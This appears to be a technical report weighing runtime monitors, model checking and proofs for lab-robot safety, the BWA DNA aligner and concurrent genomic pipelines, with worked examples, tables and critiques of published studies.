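Wrong volumes are harder to notice. In *AEGIS*, Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) studied the OT-2, a low-cost robot that transfers liquids but has no sensor to confirm that it delivered the right amount. If it dispenses only part of a sample, its log still looks normal, and the software may use the bad result to choose the next experiment.

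The documented accidents with incompatible chemicals come from ordinary work. *BioScript* (Ott, Loveless and colleagues, 2021) describes an explosion that a student caused by adding acetone to a mixture of sulfuric acid and hydrogen peroxide. A robot would also add the acetone if its script contained that step.

### Where the rules came from

RABIT is a runtime monitor that intercepts each command in a Python script before it reaches an instrument. Wattoo and colleagues took its rules from the three months of recorded commands, the checks that researchers had already written into their scripts, and the researchers themselves. When the recordings and the researchers disagreed, Wattoo and colleagues followed the researchers, which was sensible because a pattern in the recordings may be only a habit of the laboratory.

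The result was 11 general rules and 4 specific to the Hein Lab. One general rule forbids heating or stirring above a set limit. One Hein Lab rule allows a vial into the centrifuge only if a red dot on the machine faces north.

Each rule is a precondition on an action, and each action also has a postcondition. RABIT checks the precondition, lets the command run, and then reads the instruments' actual state. If that state does not match the postcondition, RABIT treats the mismatch as a malfunction and stops the experiment. Stopping can also be risky, because it might leave a robot arm holding a volatile chemical where someone could bump into it.

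### One rule in full

Suppose an arm carries vials to the dosing device one at a time. An obvious rule is that the arm may enter only if the door is open and the chamber is empty. But the arm also has to enter a full chamber to collect a vial, so this rule would leave every vial stuck inside. The chamber has to be empty only when the arm is holding something. The version below simplifies and combines three of RABIT's general rules:

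```
enter is allowed if:
    door = open
    and (hand = empty or chamber = empty)

close_door is allowed if:
    arm = outside
```

Suppose a programmer deletes the line that collects the first vial after dosing, a mistake Wattoo and colleagues give as an example. The table shows the state after each step.

| Command | Door | Chamber | Hand | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Closed | Empty | Vial A | |
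| Open the door | Open | Empty | Vial A | Allowed |
| Enter, put down the vial, leave | Open | Vial A | Empty | Allowed |
| Close the door, dose, open the door | Open | Vial A | Empty | Allowed |
| Pick up the next vial from the rack | Open | Vial A | Vial B | Allowed |
| Enter | Open | Vial A | Vial B | **Blocked** |

At the last step, the hand and the chamber are both full, so the monitor blocks the command. Without the check, vial B would hit vial A. If the programmer had instead forgotten to open the door, the monitor would have blocked the arm's first attempt to enter.

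The rules themselves can contain mistakes, and checking a design model can find them with little effort. This model has four two-valued variables, so a model checker needs to search at most 16 states. It would confirm the invariant that the arm is never inside the device while the door is closed. Without the rule for `close_door`, it would return a counterexample in which the door opens, the arm enters, and the door closes. Gujarati and colleagues describe one of the Hein Lab's crashes as the door running into the arm, which is the kind of accident this rule should prevent.

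The invariant holds for every possible script, provided the monitor checks every command and its variables match the actual state of the laboratory. For example, if the arm drops a vial while moving it, the monitor may still record the hand as full.

### Which faults RABIT caught

Wattoo and colleagues first broke each rule on purpose, and RABIT detected every violation. They then asked a collaborator to edit working scripts as an inexperienced programmer might. These tests used inexpensive robot arms and cardboard or toy instruments, so a crash would do little damage.

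The collaborator made 16 potentially unsafe changes. RABIT detected 8 of them at first, 12 after the researchers modified it, and 13 with the help of a simulator that checks the arm's path. The initial detection rate of 50% is the best guide to how RABIT would handle unfamiliar mistakes, because the researchers improved RABIT after seeing these changes.

| Fault | Result |
|---|---|
| Arm enters through a closed door, or the door closes on the arm | Caught |
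| Arm moves down into its platform | Caught if the hand was empty; caught with a vial only after a fix |
| Two arms collide | Missed; the fix lets only one arm move at a time or gives each its own space |
| Arm fails to pick up a vial and carries on | Missed, because the gripper had no sensor |
| Arm silently skips a move it cannot calculate | Missed; caught when replayed in the simulator |

After the modifications, RABIT caught all six faults that could have broken expensive equipment, but only one of the three that would have wasted chemicals. It raised no false alarms, which matters because researchers ignore or remove safeguards that interrupt them too often. Another laboratory at the university had stopped using sensors meant to protect people, partly because of possible false alarms.

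Explicit rules also compare well with learned ones. Gujarati and colleagues trained statistical models on sequences of commands to detect unusual runs. The models flagged all three crashes, but also 4 to 9 of the 22 normal runs, depending on the model.

RABIT adds about 0.03 seconds to each command, or about 2 seconds with the simulator. In a trial with one Hein Lab researcher, entering the instruments' details took about three hours and debugging those details took another four. One error was a minus sign in a position. This configuration is part of the trusted base, because the monitor protects the wrong part of the room if a position is wrong.

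### Rejecting a protocol before it starts

A monitor may stop an experiment halfway and waste the samples. BioScript, a programming language for chips that move tiny droplets, instead checks the whole protocol in advance. Its compiler gives each liquid one or more of 68 types, which correspond to groups of chemicals that US government agencies have classified by how they react. A table lists what each pair of groups can produce and which pairs are hazardous. The compiler rejects the protocol if any possible combination in a `mix` command is hazardous.

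The compiler gives a mixture the types of its ingredients as well as those of its products, because traces of the ingredients may remain. It also treats each liquid as used up once it is mixed, so a later command cannot use the same droplet. Ott and colleagues proved that, under their model of the chemistry, a protocol the compiler accepts never performs a forbidden mix or uses a missing liquid.

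The BioScript compiler rejected all five programs that recreated real accidents. It accepted all of the dozen or so safe protocols tested, and checking a protocol took less than two seconds on average. But BioScript's types ignore temperature, acidity, volume and concentration, so the compiler could accept a mixture that becomes dangerous only when heated, or reject one too dilute to cause harm. Researchers who need a hazardous reaction can override a rejection.

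AEGIS checks OT-2 protocols for a different kind of mistake. Its 22 rules describe good practice in common biological tests, such as using a fresh pipette tip between a DNA sample and the control that should contain no DNA. A language model reads the rules and the code and reports violations. Setty and colleagues tried five models on 24 protocols, and each model found all 13 errors that the team had planted. The models also found a real tip-reuse error in two of the 11 supposedly correct protocols, which came from the robot manufacturer's examples.

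With the rules, the models raised one to three false alarms, compared with three to eight without them. A simple pattern search missed five errors, mostly because finding them required following the program through loops and functions. Each planted error broke exactly one rule that the models had been given, which makes the perfect detection rate less impressive. A language model's reading is also not a proof, and it could miss a violation in another protocol.

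Checking the code cannot show how much liquid the robot delivered, so AEGIS adds a camera. In recorded tests, its image analysis caught 23 of 36 physical failures and raised false alarms on 6 of 10 normal transfers. In live tests, the standard system caught partial dispensing in three of five runs with red dye, three of five with yellow dye, and none of five with water. More expensive robots measure pressure in the pipette, which is probably a better solution than analyzing the code further.

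### Experiments planned by language models

Language models can now write these protocols and operate the instruments, but a fluent plan does not prevent the most common failures in self-driving laboratories. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026) reports that these failures involve broken constraints, such as mixtures that clog a dispenser or set too early.

*LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to turn written safety rules into runtime monitors automatically. For example, a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with bleach becomes a check on every pouring, transferring or mixing command. In tests on 70 unsafe scenarios, monitors built from rules that people had translated correctly caught 54. The other 16 needed checks that did not exist, such as one that tracks the heat from a reaction. Monitors built from a language model's translations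 caught 41 and missed another 13 because of translation errors. All of this work took place in simulation.

*Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes a stronger guarantee for quantities that change continuously, such as temperature. The method, called a control barrier function, limits how fast a system may approach a boundary. If the boundary is 80 °C, a simple version is:

```
rate of temperature rise <= 0.1 × (80 - temperature)
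```

The temperature is allowed to rise by at most 1 °C a minute at 70 °C and 0.1 °C a minute at 79 °C. If a planned command would heat the mixture faster, the controller changes the command just enough to meet the limit. The guarantee requires an accurate model of how the mixture heats and cools. If an unfamiliar reaction at 79 °C raised the temperature by 2 °C a minute on its own, turning off the heater would not be enough, and the laboratory might not learn this until the reaction had started.

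*Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, published in October 2026, proposes using Safe-SDL to check commands before they run, but systematic safety tests on real hardware have not yet been done.

Simpler guards are already practical. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a laboratory in which a remote AI agent uses a robot to run experiments. The server will not start until a technician has completed the setup, and it will not use a robot that has no vials. If the same fault occurs twice in a row, a person has to intervene. The server stores the count permanently, so restarting it does not clear the fault. None of these rules requires judging whether the agent's plan is good chemistry.

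### What a rule needs to know

| Property | Example | What the check depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | Open the door before entering | The state of each device |
| Occupancy | Never put two vials in one chamber | Where every vial is |
| Requested volume | Never order more than the vial can hold | The starting volume and simple arithmetic |
| Delivered volume | The vial received what the script ordered | A scale, pressure sensor or camera |
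| Collision | The arm's path is clear | Accurate shapes and positions |
| Compatibility | Never mix an acid with bleach | Correct labels and known reactions |
| Heat or gas | The reaction stays below 80 °C | Reaction rates, which may be unknown |

Exact rules work well for checking sequence, occupancy and requested volume. The main difficulty is keeping the software's record consistent with the real laboratory, and a sensor may help with that more than a proof. Collision rules are easy to write but depend on measurements. When Wattoo and colleagues tried to put two inexpensive robot arms in one coordinate system, the positions were off by an average of 3 centimeters.

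Chemical rules are reliable only for substances and conditions that someone has already studied. Laboratories often exist to study new ones, so they still need physical protection such as ventilation, small quantities and independent temperature cutoffs.

### When a runtime monitor is enough

A runtime monitor is enough when it can observe the relevant state, when refusing one command prevents the harm, and when the experiment can stop safely. Most collisions with doors and instruments meet these conditions. The monitor also keeps working when a researcher or a language model writes a new script, whereas a proof about one script doesn't cover the next. The seven hours of setup for RABIT cost about $900 at the $1,000 a day used earlier, and preventing one broken instrument would probably repay that.

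Checks before the run are worth adding when samples are irreplaceable or stopping halfway is dangerous. They take little work to add if the protocol is already in a language that supports them, but moving a whole laboratory to a new language is much harder to justify.

Evidence from working laboratories is very limited. The tests of RABIT's 16 faults used mock-ups, and its trial in the Hein Lab involved one researcher. Wattoo and colleagues warn that its detection rate may not hold in practice. Setty and colleagues ran their live tests on one robot, with five runs per condition. None of the studies of RABIT, BioScript, AEGIS or LabGuard compares accident rates before and after a laboratory adopted the checks, so nobody yet knows how many accidents the checks prevent.

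A runtime monitor is worth adopting for most laboratories, but a proof of the control software is not. Model checking the monitor's rules is also worthwhile because it takes little work and can reveal a missing rule. Proving the monitor's code correct would make more sense for a company that supplies the same monitor to hundreds of laboratories, or for a laboratory where one wrong command could release a toxic gas.

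## DNA sequence alignment software: code checks and proofs on small models

An error in software that analyzes DNA can leave results that look normal. Sequencing machines read a patient's DNA as millions of short pieces, called reads. A program called an aligner finds where each read belongs on a standard human genome, called the reference. Other software then lists the places where the patient's DNA differs from the reference, and doctors look for differences linked to disease. An altered result could lead a doctor to prescribe a drug that is useless or toxic for that patient, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Personalized medicine software vulnerability uncovered by Sandia researchers*.

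Suppose the reference is GATTACAGATCACA and the read is GATCACA. The aligner adds 1 point for each matching letter and subtracts 4 for each mismatch. If the read starts at the first letter of the reference, six letters match and one does not, for a score of 2. If it starts at the eighth, all seven match, for a score of 7. The aligner places the read at the eighth letter, and the patient appears to have no mutation. If a bug lowered the second score to 1, the aligner would place the read at the first letter without crashing, and the patient would appear to have a mutation at the fourth letter.

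Even an aligner that works correctly can put a read in the wrong place. If the read came from the first position and the patient has a mutation, the aligner still chooses the eighth, and the mutation disappears from the results. The letters alone are not enough to determine where the read came from. Aligners also take shortcuts, because comparing every read with every position would take far too long. So nobody can prove that an aligner puts every read in the right place, although some of its parts have exact specifications.

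### What the model checker flagged in BWA

The Burrows-Wheeler Aligner (BWA) is one of the most widely used aligners, and more than 50,000 studies cite it. In *Formal Verification of Bioinformatics Software using Model Checking and Theorem Proving*, Weerasena, Jayasena and colleagues (2024) applied three kinds of check to BWA and six other tools and libraries. Their copy of the paper gives the journal as *Briefings in Bioinformatics* and the year as 2024, but the acceptance date is blank.

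They first ran CBMC, the bounded model checker for C, on two functions from BWA and two from BiopLib, a library for protein structures.

| Function | Properties checked | Properties that failed |
|---|---|---|
| `blVecDist` (BiopLib) | 53 | 28 |
| `blFreePDBStruct` (BiopLib) | 45 | 0 |
| `re_split` (BWA) | 190 | 7 |
| `bwa_gen_cigar2` (BWA) | 425 | 164 |

CBMC can generate such properties automatically, for example that a sum does not overflow or that a pointer refers to valid memory. A single line of code may need several of these properties, and a bad input can violate dozens.

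The last function in the table works out, letter by letter, how a read lines up with its place on the reference. It calls a helper that copies the relevant stretch of the reference into memory. DNA has two strands, and BWA numbers the positions along one strand and then continues along the other, so a reference of length 2 has positions from 0 to 4. Simplified, the helper does this:

```
get_seq(length, start, end):
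    if end > 2 * length:
        end = 2 * length
    if start >= length or end <= length:
        allocate(end - start)
```

Weerasena and colleagues give a counterexample with a length of 2, a start of 7 and an end of 8. The end is greater than 4, so the helper lowers it to 4. The start is at least 2, so the helper then tries to allocate 4 − 7 = −3 bytes. The computer represents memory sizes as non-negative numbers, so on a 64-bit machine −3 becomes about 18 quintillion, and the allocation fails.

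### Whether BWA can supply those inputs

The counterexample is a request for position 7 of a reference that ends at 4. It matters only if some other part of BWA can make such a request. In the source code of version 0.7.18 (Debian's *bwa.c*), `bwa_gen_cigar2` rejects a range whose start is not before its end or that crosses from one strand to the other. A range from 7 to 8 passes both checks, and the function does not check whether the range lies within the reference.

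BWA-MEM, the program's main alignment method, makes that check earlier. When it selects a stretch of the reference to compare with a read, it limits the range to twice the reference length. The alignment it builds stays inside that range, so it should never request position 7 of 4. Like the corrected dose function, the helper lacks a safeguard, but this is a bug only if a caller breaks the helper's precondition.

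Weerasena and colleagues warn that the flaw could make BWA silently skip or misplace whole batches of reads. In BWA-MEM, a crash seems more likely. After calling the helper, `bwa_gen_cigar2` compares the length it received with the length it requested and returns no result if they differ. Its caller would then try to read the missing result.

BWA users have seen similar crashes on real data. In *Error using bwasw (bwa 0.7.15-r1140)*, forum user azaharamft reported that an alternative alignment method tried to allocate about minus 9 quintillion bytes on some samples. The program printed an error and left an empty output file. Another user, Cacau, found that an older version stopped because a stretch of the reference did not have the expected length. BWA's *Release 0.7.17* (2017) also describes a 2014 fix for a crash that occurred when an alignment crossed from one strand to the other. Mistakes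 at these boundaries are therefore a real problem, though all three crashes stopped the program instead of quietly changing a result.

CBMC also flagged possible divisions by zero. The two divisions in `bwa_gen_cigar2` are by the penalties for lengthening a gap in the alignment. Users can set these penalties, so entering zero could trigger the problem, but one check when the program starts would prevent it. Even an actual division by zero can be harmless. Minimap2, another aligner, had two, fixed in 2019, that never affected an alignment because the program did not use the results (minimap2's *Release 2.31-r1302* (2026), which includes the older release notes).

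The 164 failed properties are therefore not 164 bugs. Counting the bugs would require grouping the failures by cause and tracing each cause back to the callers. Weerasena and colleagues explain only one failure in detail and do not list the preconditions they gave CBMC. Without preconditions, the checker may try inputs that BWA never produces. For the helper, it would be quicker to add one line that compares the start and end again after lowering the end, so that the question about callers no longer matters.

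It is unclear whether BWA's maintainers consider any of this a bug, and Weerasena and colleagues do not mention contacting them. Anaconda's *bwa* page, which lists ready-to-install copies, shows one version after 0.7.18, packaged in March 2025.

### Property-based tests under another name

For the second kind of check, Weerasena and colleagues wrote properties for eight data structures common in genomics and tested them in BWA and four other tools. They call this model checking, but the tool they used, RapidCheck, is a property-based testing library, so a pass means only that RapidCheck found no failing input. They report the properties and how long each group of properties took to test, from about 2 to 6 seconds, but not which properties passed.

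Some of the properties are exact and worth testing. For instance, a Bloom filter is a compact record of the short sequences a program has already processed. It may occasionally report a sequence that was never added, but it must report every sequence that was. A test can insert a sequence, look it up, and fail if the filter doesn't report it.

Another property wrongly applies an error limit to every run of HyperLogLog, a method that uses a fixed number of counters, *m*, to estimate how many different sequences a data set contains. The limit is 1.04/√*m*, or 3.25% for 1,024 counters. That formula gives the standard error, a measure of how far estimates typically stray, so a correct program should exceed it on roughly a third of data sets. A failed test would therefore not show that the code is faulty.

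The one failure Weerasena and colleagues describe was in SDSL, a library of compressed data structures. Its `select` function finds the position of a given occurrence of a letter. In GATTACA, the third A is at position 7. A request for the fourth A stops the program, because there isn't one. They would prefer an empty result, since the calling code may not have a count of the letter. But it can get that count from another function, `rank`. Stopping may also be safer, because a program that ignored the empty result could continue with a wrong position.

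### Theorems about 178 and 36 lines

The third kind of check did produce proofs, but they apply to small models, not to the tools' code. Weerasena and colleagues wrote the models in Rosette, a language that turns programs into formulas for an SMT solver. The first model has 178 lines and covers simple operations on DNA, such as adding a letter or producing the opposite strand. The solver checked ten theorems about it in 116 seconds. The second model has 36 lines and covers one step of alignment. Checking it took 54 seconds.

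BWA has 13,814 lines of C by Debian's count. Nothing connects that code to either model, not even a line-by-line copy like the one for GlucOS, so the Rosette theorems would still be true if BWA had a bug.

Some of the theorems are also weaker than their descriptions. Weerasena and colleagues say one shows that adding a letter works for every sequence, but the printed version covers only six sequences and five letters. An ordinary test could check those 30 combinations in an instant. The model and the theorem use the same built-in operation to join the letters, so the check could hardly fail.

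The alignment theorem concerns maximal exact matches, which aligners use as starting points. These are stretches where the read and the reference agree and that cannot be extended in either direction. The stated aim was to guarantee that the program finds all of them, but the theorem requires only that any match the program finds is maximal. A program that never finds a match meets this requirement. A complete specification would also require the program to report every maximal match.

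The printed test for whether a match can grow is wrong too. If the reference is AACG and the read is ACG, the read matches the last three letters of the reference. This match uses the whole read, so it cannot grow. But the test compares the reference letter just before the match with the first letter of the read, and because both are A, it wrongly classifies the match as able to grow to the left. A correct program would therefore violate the theorem. Since Weerasena and colleagues report that the theorem held, their model probably excludes such inputs or differs from the printed code.

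### Cheaper ways to find silent errors

Metamorphic testing helps check a program when nobody knows the correct output. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect, runs the program again and compares the two results. Giannoulatou, Park and colleagues applied it to three widely used aligners in *Verification and validation of bioinformatics software without a gold standard* (2014), because realistic data with known answers is often unavailable.

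Two simple tests show how this works for an aligner. Shuffling the order of the reads should not change where each read aligns. Replacing a read with its reverse complement should switch the strand it aligns to but leave its position unchanged. A laboratory can run both tests on its own patients' data without writing a model.

A difference between the runs does not always indicate a bug. BWA-MEM estimates the usual distance between paired reads separately for each batch, so shuffling the reads can change where a few of them align even if the code works as designed. A hospital might still object to a diagnosis that depends on the order of reads in a file. Metamorphic tests also miss errors that affect both runs equally, such as a wrong letter in the reference sequence.

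Comparing two versions of a program can reveal errors that users and tests have missed. In May 2026, minimap2's developers fixed two bugs that had existed for years. One sometimes labeled alignments incorrectly, and the other occasionally made the program read outside its memory. Jeremy Wang, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, found both while translating the program into Rust. The fixes changed some alignments. CBMC could look for the memory error with a built-in check, but finding the labeling error would require a specification of what each label means.

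bwa-mem3's *Correctness Fixes* describes an error that is harder to notice. bwa-mem3, a faster successor to BWA-MEM, uses special processor instructions to score many reads at once. For a minority of reads, this code overestimated the score of the second-best position, which took 2 to 18 points off their mapping quality (a measure of confidence in a read's position). The versions for several types of processor had the same error.

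A mapping quality of *Q* means the estimated chance of a wrong position is 10^(−*Q*/10). A drop from 30 to 12 raises that chance from 0.1% to about 6%. Software that looks for mutations often ignores reads with low mapping quality, so an error like this could hide a real mutation.

Fast scoring code is a good candidate for verification because it has a simple specification, which is to return the same score as a slow, plain version. Developers should first run both versions on millions of random reads. A bounded model checker could then compare them on every possible pair of short sequences, including the ties and repeats that random reads seldom produce.

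### Errors that no proof of the aligner would catch

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, found that BWA obtained the reference genome from government servers over an insecure connection. An attacker could intercept the file and send it on with a malicious program that altered the patient's data during alignment. The researchers demonstrated this in a simulation, with one server sending the real reference and another intercepting it. BWA's developers then issued a patch, and Sandia knew of no real attack. Debian (2019) added the developers' fix for a BWA security flaw, possibly the same one, on March 30, 2019.

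A proof that BWA reads files safely could rule out some attacks that use a malicious file to take over the program. It would not show that the reference genome is genuine, and even a fully verified aligner would produce false results from a false reference. An encrypted connection protects the reference file during transfer, and a checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents, can reveal any later change.

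Weerasena and colleagues begin their case for verification with flawed analysis that invalidated several papers about microbes in tumors. This is a poor example because the errors were in the data analysis, and a proof of the aligner would not have caught them. If a database of bacterial genomes contains a stretch of human DNA by mistake, an aligner that works correctly will match a patient's reads to it, and the analysis will list a bacterium that was never in the tumor. To catch this, researchers have to check the database and run samples known to contain no bacteria.

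### Which parts suit proof

| Part of the software | What "correct" means | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| File reading and position arithmetic | Never uses memory outside its bounds | Bounded model checking |
| Index of the reference | Counts and positions match a direct search | Property-based tests, then a proof |
| Fast scoring code | Same score as the plain version | Random comparison, then model checking |
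| Shortcuts for choosing positions | Rarely misses the true position | Reference data |
| Mapping quality | Stated error rate matches the real one | Reference data |
| Reference genome and databases | Genuine and free of contamination | Checksums, expert review and control samples |

Reference data means reads whose true origin the tester knows, either because a program simulated them or because researchers have already studied the sample thoroughly. Testing on reference data is the only way to judge the fourth and fifth rows, because they have no exact rule to prove. Li (2026), in *Fast genomic read alignment with minibwa*, reports that a new aligner is about four times as fast as BWA-MEM at comparable accuracy. A proof could not establish this, because the result depends on how both programs perform on real or realistic DNA.

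At the $400 per line used earlier, verifying all of BWA would cost about $5.5 million, and the proof would still not show that BWA places reads correctly. BWA has had only two releases since 2017, so a proof would need little upkeep. But users may move to faster aligners, and a proof about BWA's code would not apply to those. A verified index that many aligners share would be a better investment, especially if AI can write most of the proof.

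Checking an aligner for memory errors is worthwhile if someone writes realistic preconditions and traces each failure back to the calling code, but verifying a whole aligner is not. A laboratory that uses an aligner for diagnosis should first run samples with known mutations through its entire analysis, and repeat this after every update. This tests the aligner, the reference and the settings together, though it may miss failures that depend on timing when many machines share the work.

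## Concurrent genomic pipelines: checking the design before writing the code

Large genomic studies divide their work among thousands of machines, which can fail in ways that a single computer cannot. *Trellis for efficient data and task management* (Ross, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes Trellis, a system that searched 100,000 genomes from US veterans for mutations. Each genome needed about 150 tasks, or about 15 million in total. Most of the computing ran on cheap cloud machines that the provider could take back at any time.

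### How shared work goes wrong

When one machine stops responding, the others cannot detect whether it has crashed or is only slow. Pipelines usually reassign its task to another machine, but if the first was only slow, both may finish and record a result. A machine can also crash while writing a file and leave a partial result that looks complete.

These failures depend on the order of events, so tests seldom reproduce them. If two workers take ten steps each, the steps can interleave in 184,756 ways, and each test run covers only one.

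Trellis had a concurrency problem in how it started its main analysis. Sequencing machines often deliver a genome in several parts, and Trellis had to prepare every part before the analysis could begin. Whenever a part was ready, Trellis queried its database to check whether the others were, and started the analysis if so. If two parts finished at almost the same moment, both queries could find every part ready, and Trellis would run the analysis twice.

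The team made each query record a job request that later queries would find. This greatly reduced the duplicates, but 733 still occurred, and for 80% of them the database held two requests. The team also suspected the message service, which is guaranteed to deliver each message at least once and so may deliver it twice. A monitoring program stopped 90% of the duplicate analyses. Ross and colleagues do not report any wrong results from the duplicates.

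A failure in Nextflow, a workflow engine that runs the steps of an analysis in order and can resume after a crash, produced a wrong result. oalmelid-gel (2024) reported in *Resume from crashed head job caused process and its downstream dependency* that a network outage had cut off the machine running Nextflow while its tasks finished normally elsewhere. When the user resumed the analysis the next day, Nextflow ran one task again in its old directory. That directory still held a file from the first run marking the task as finished, so Nextflow immediately started the next step. The task kept writing for another ten minutes, so the next step read an incomplete file and returned a false negative.

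Two maintainers first replied that Nextflow should never reuse a directory this way. One of them then found the mistaken assumption that a task missing from Nextflow's records also had no directory. Nextflow records a task only after detecting that it has finished, and in this case Nextflow had crashed before doing so. Writing the assumption down as an invariant and checking whether it held after a crash at any step would have exposed the error.

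Apache Spark, a general engine for processing data on many machines, has had several similar bugs. One could put duplicate data in the output. In another, two attempts at the same task shared a temporary folder, and when one attempt failed, its cleanup deleted the other's data. Spark developers found that bug only after tracing missing data back to it.

### Two workers and one batch of samples

A small design model shows how such a bug arises. In the model, a pipeline counts how many of 1,000 people carry a mutation. It divides their samples into ten batches, called shards. To process a shard, a worker takes a lease, a lock that expires after a set time. The worker then counts the carriers in the shard and adds them to the study's total. If the worker crashes, the lease expires and another worker can take the shard.

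The model follows one shard. `free` records whether a worker may take it, `latest` is the number of the newest lease, `number[w]` is the lease number that worker `w` holds, and `added` is how many times the shard has entered the total. At the start, `free` is true and everything else is 0.

```
take(w):    allowed if free and number[w] = 0
            latest = latest + 1
            number[w] = latest
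            free = false

expire:     allowed if not free and added = 0
            free = true

commit(w):  allowed if number[w] > 0
            added = added + 1
            number[w] = 0
            free = false
```

The model leaves out the counting itself, which has no effect on who may commit. Pauses need no step of their own, because a paused worker is simply one that does nothing while others act. In TLA+, the last step looks like this, where a prime marks a variable's value after the step:

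```
Commit(w) == /\ number[w] > 0
             /\ added' = added + 1
             /\ number' = [number EXCEPT ![w] = 0]
             /\ free' = FALSE
             /\ UNCHANGED latest
```

The invariant `added <= 1` means that no sample enters the total twice. Like the pump that always returns 0, a pipeline that never commits anything satisfies it, so the specification must also require that every shard eventually enters the total. Properties about what must eventually happen are called liveness properties.

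With two workers, A and B, the model can reach only 15 states. A model checker would search them all almost instantly and return a five-step counterexample:

| Step | Shard free? | A's lease | B's lease | Times added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Yes | None | None | 0 |
| A takes the shard, then pauses | No | 1 | None | 0 |
| The lease expires | Yes | 1 | None | 0 |
| B takes the shard | No | 1 | 2 | 0 |
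| B commits | No | 1 | None | 1 |
| A wakes up and commits | No | None | None | **2** |

If 5 of the 1,000 people carry the mutation and 3 of them are in this shard, the study reports 8 carriers among 1,100 people. Spark had a bug with nearly the same sequence of events, which Woody describes in *OutputCommitCoordinator should not allow commits for already failed tasks*. Spark could declare a task failed because its worker had stopped responding, possibly during a pause to clear memory. The worker could then recover and commit anyway, which made every retry fail.

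*How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) explains why it is not enough for A to check its lease just before committing. A can pause between the check and the write, or the network can delay the write until the lease has expired. GitHub once had network delays of about 90 seconds, and the database HBase used to have this bug. A model checker will find the problem only if the model treats the check and the write as separate steps; otherwise, it will pass the faulty design.

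The database should check the lease number itself, in the same indivisible step that updates the total:

```
commit(w):  allowed if number[w] > 0
            if number[w] = latest:
                added = added + 1
                free = false
            number[w] = 0
```

Now A tries to commit with lease 1 when the latest is 2, and the database refuses it. Each lease number goes to one worker, so only one worker can hold the latest. After that worker commits, the shard never becomes free again, so no worker can get a newer lease. This short proof holds for any number of workers and leases, whereas a model checker would need a limit on both.

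In Kleppmann's version of the rule, storage rejects any write with a lease number lower than the highest it has already processed. That protects a file from an old worker's late write, but not a running total. If A woke up and committed before B, the database would accept both writes, lease 1 and then lease 2.

The repaired model still assumes that each commit message arrives once. A message service like the one Trellis used could deliver B's commit twice, with the latest number both times. The model checker would find this if someone added repeated delivery to the model, and the database could prevent it by also refusing any shard it has already added.

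### What Amazon found

The best evidence that design models are worth the effort comes from Amazon Web Services. Newcombe, Rath and colleagues reported in *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015) that seven teams had used TLA+ on ten large systems. Engineers at every level learned it and got useful results in two to three weeks. Some started with PlusCal, a companion language that looks more like ordinary code.

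| Design | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and recovery in the DynamoDB database | About two weeks, including learning TLA+ | One bug that could lose data, then two more in other algorithms |
| Network algorithm for the S3 storage service | About two weeks, for two versions of the model | Two bugs, plus others in proposed changes |
| Algorithm with a known bug | Two weeks, including learning TLA+ | The bug, within seconds, and a flaw in the team's planned fix |
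| Another algorithm, by the same engineer | Not reported | No bugs, but several ambiguities in the documentation |

The shortest sequence that triggered the DynamoDB data-loss bug had 35 steps. Design reviews, code reviews and extensive testing with simulated network faults had all missed the bug. The engineer's detailed informal proofs had found several other bugs but not this one.

The third row compares most directly with testing, which had taken months to expose the same bug. The comparison is biased in the model's favor because the engineer already knew there was a bug to find. In another case, two engineers independently wrote very different models of one algorithm, and both models exposed the same critical bug, so the method does not seem to depend on one person's style.

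Ten years later, Brooker and Desai described much wider use, mostly with P instead of TLA+. The S3 team used P when it changed the service so that anyone reading a file immediately after an update would get the new version. The model exposed several design bugs early. Modeling also helped engineers shorten the Aurora database's commit procedure from two network round trips to one and a half without weakening its guarantees.

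Both accounts come from Amazon employees who promoted these methods, and neither measures what better testing would have found in the same time. The DynamoDB bug is still strong evidence because the team had already tested that system unusually thoroughly.

### How far this transfers to a research group

At Amazon's scale, rare failures are common. In 2013, S3 regularly handled 1.1 million requests a second, so a one-in-a-billion coincidence would have happened about every 15 minutes. The same coincidence would have had about a 1.5% chance of happening across all 15 million Trellis tasks. A research group mainly has to worry about more frequent races, some of which ordinary monitoring will reveal.

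The losses are usually smaller too. Three weeks of an engineer's time costs $15,000 at the $1,000 a day used earlier. Ross and colleagues call their main analysis the "$5 GATK pipeline", presumably after its price per genome. At that price, the 733 duplicates would have cost about $3,700 even if all of them had run to completion. Preventing them would not have paid for an engineer to learn TLA+, although someone who already knew it could have modeled the request rule in a day or two.

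Many pipeline problems have nothing to do with the order of events. *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026), a study of the nf-core collection of Nextflow pipelines, lists software updates, broken containers, invalid inputs and poor documentation among the common difficulties, and a model of the commit rule would help with none of these.

Fast-changing code is less of an obstacle to checking a design than to proving code. A laboratory might replace its aligner or add a quality check every week without changing how workers take shards and commit results. The model needs an update only when those rules change, so the laboratory avoids most of the $450,000 in upkeep estimated earlier for proving a research pipeline's code.

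A model is more valuable when the pipeline takes actions that are hard to undo. Trellis deletes intermediate files, often more than 300 gigabytes per genome, once it has five kinds of essential results. Developers could use a model to check whether a duplicate analysis might still need those files. Trellis keeps the original sequencing data, so a mistake would probably only require another run. Checking the deletion rule first would matter much more if the pipeline also deleted the original data.

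### From the design to the code

When engineers asked how they could know that the code matched the verified design, Newcombe and colleagues answered, "we do not know." In Apache Spark, for example, a coordinator gives one attempt at a task the exclusive right to commit, and is meant to release that right if the attempt fails. Spark developers found that the code identified attempts by one kind of number in one place and another kind elsewhere, so the coordinator never released the right and Spark retried forever. A correct design model would not have revealed this bug, and the existing tests missed it because they replaced too many real components with stand-ins.

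Trace checking compares what the software did with what the model allows. AWS does this with its PObserve tool, using logs from tests and live systems. For the shard example, the pipeline would log every lease, expiry and commit with its lease number. A short script could then replay the log through the model and report any commit that the model forbids. This checks only the events that happened, but it checks the behaviour of the real code and could run after every analysis.

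Deterministic simulation can test orders of events that have not yet occurred. It runs the real code in a single thread and controls the clock, the order of messages and which worker acts next. A test can pause one worker after it takes the lease, let another finish, and then resume the first. It can also try many random orders and replay any failure exactly. AWS has released two tools for this, shuttle and turmoil. A genomics group would probably have to replace slow external programs such as BWA with fast substitutes, which is acceptable if the test concerns only the order of events.

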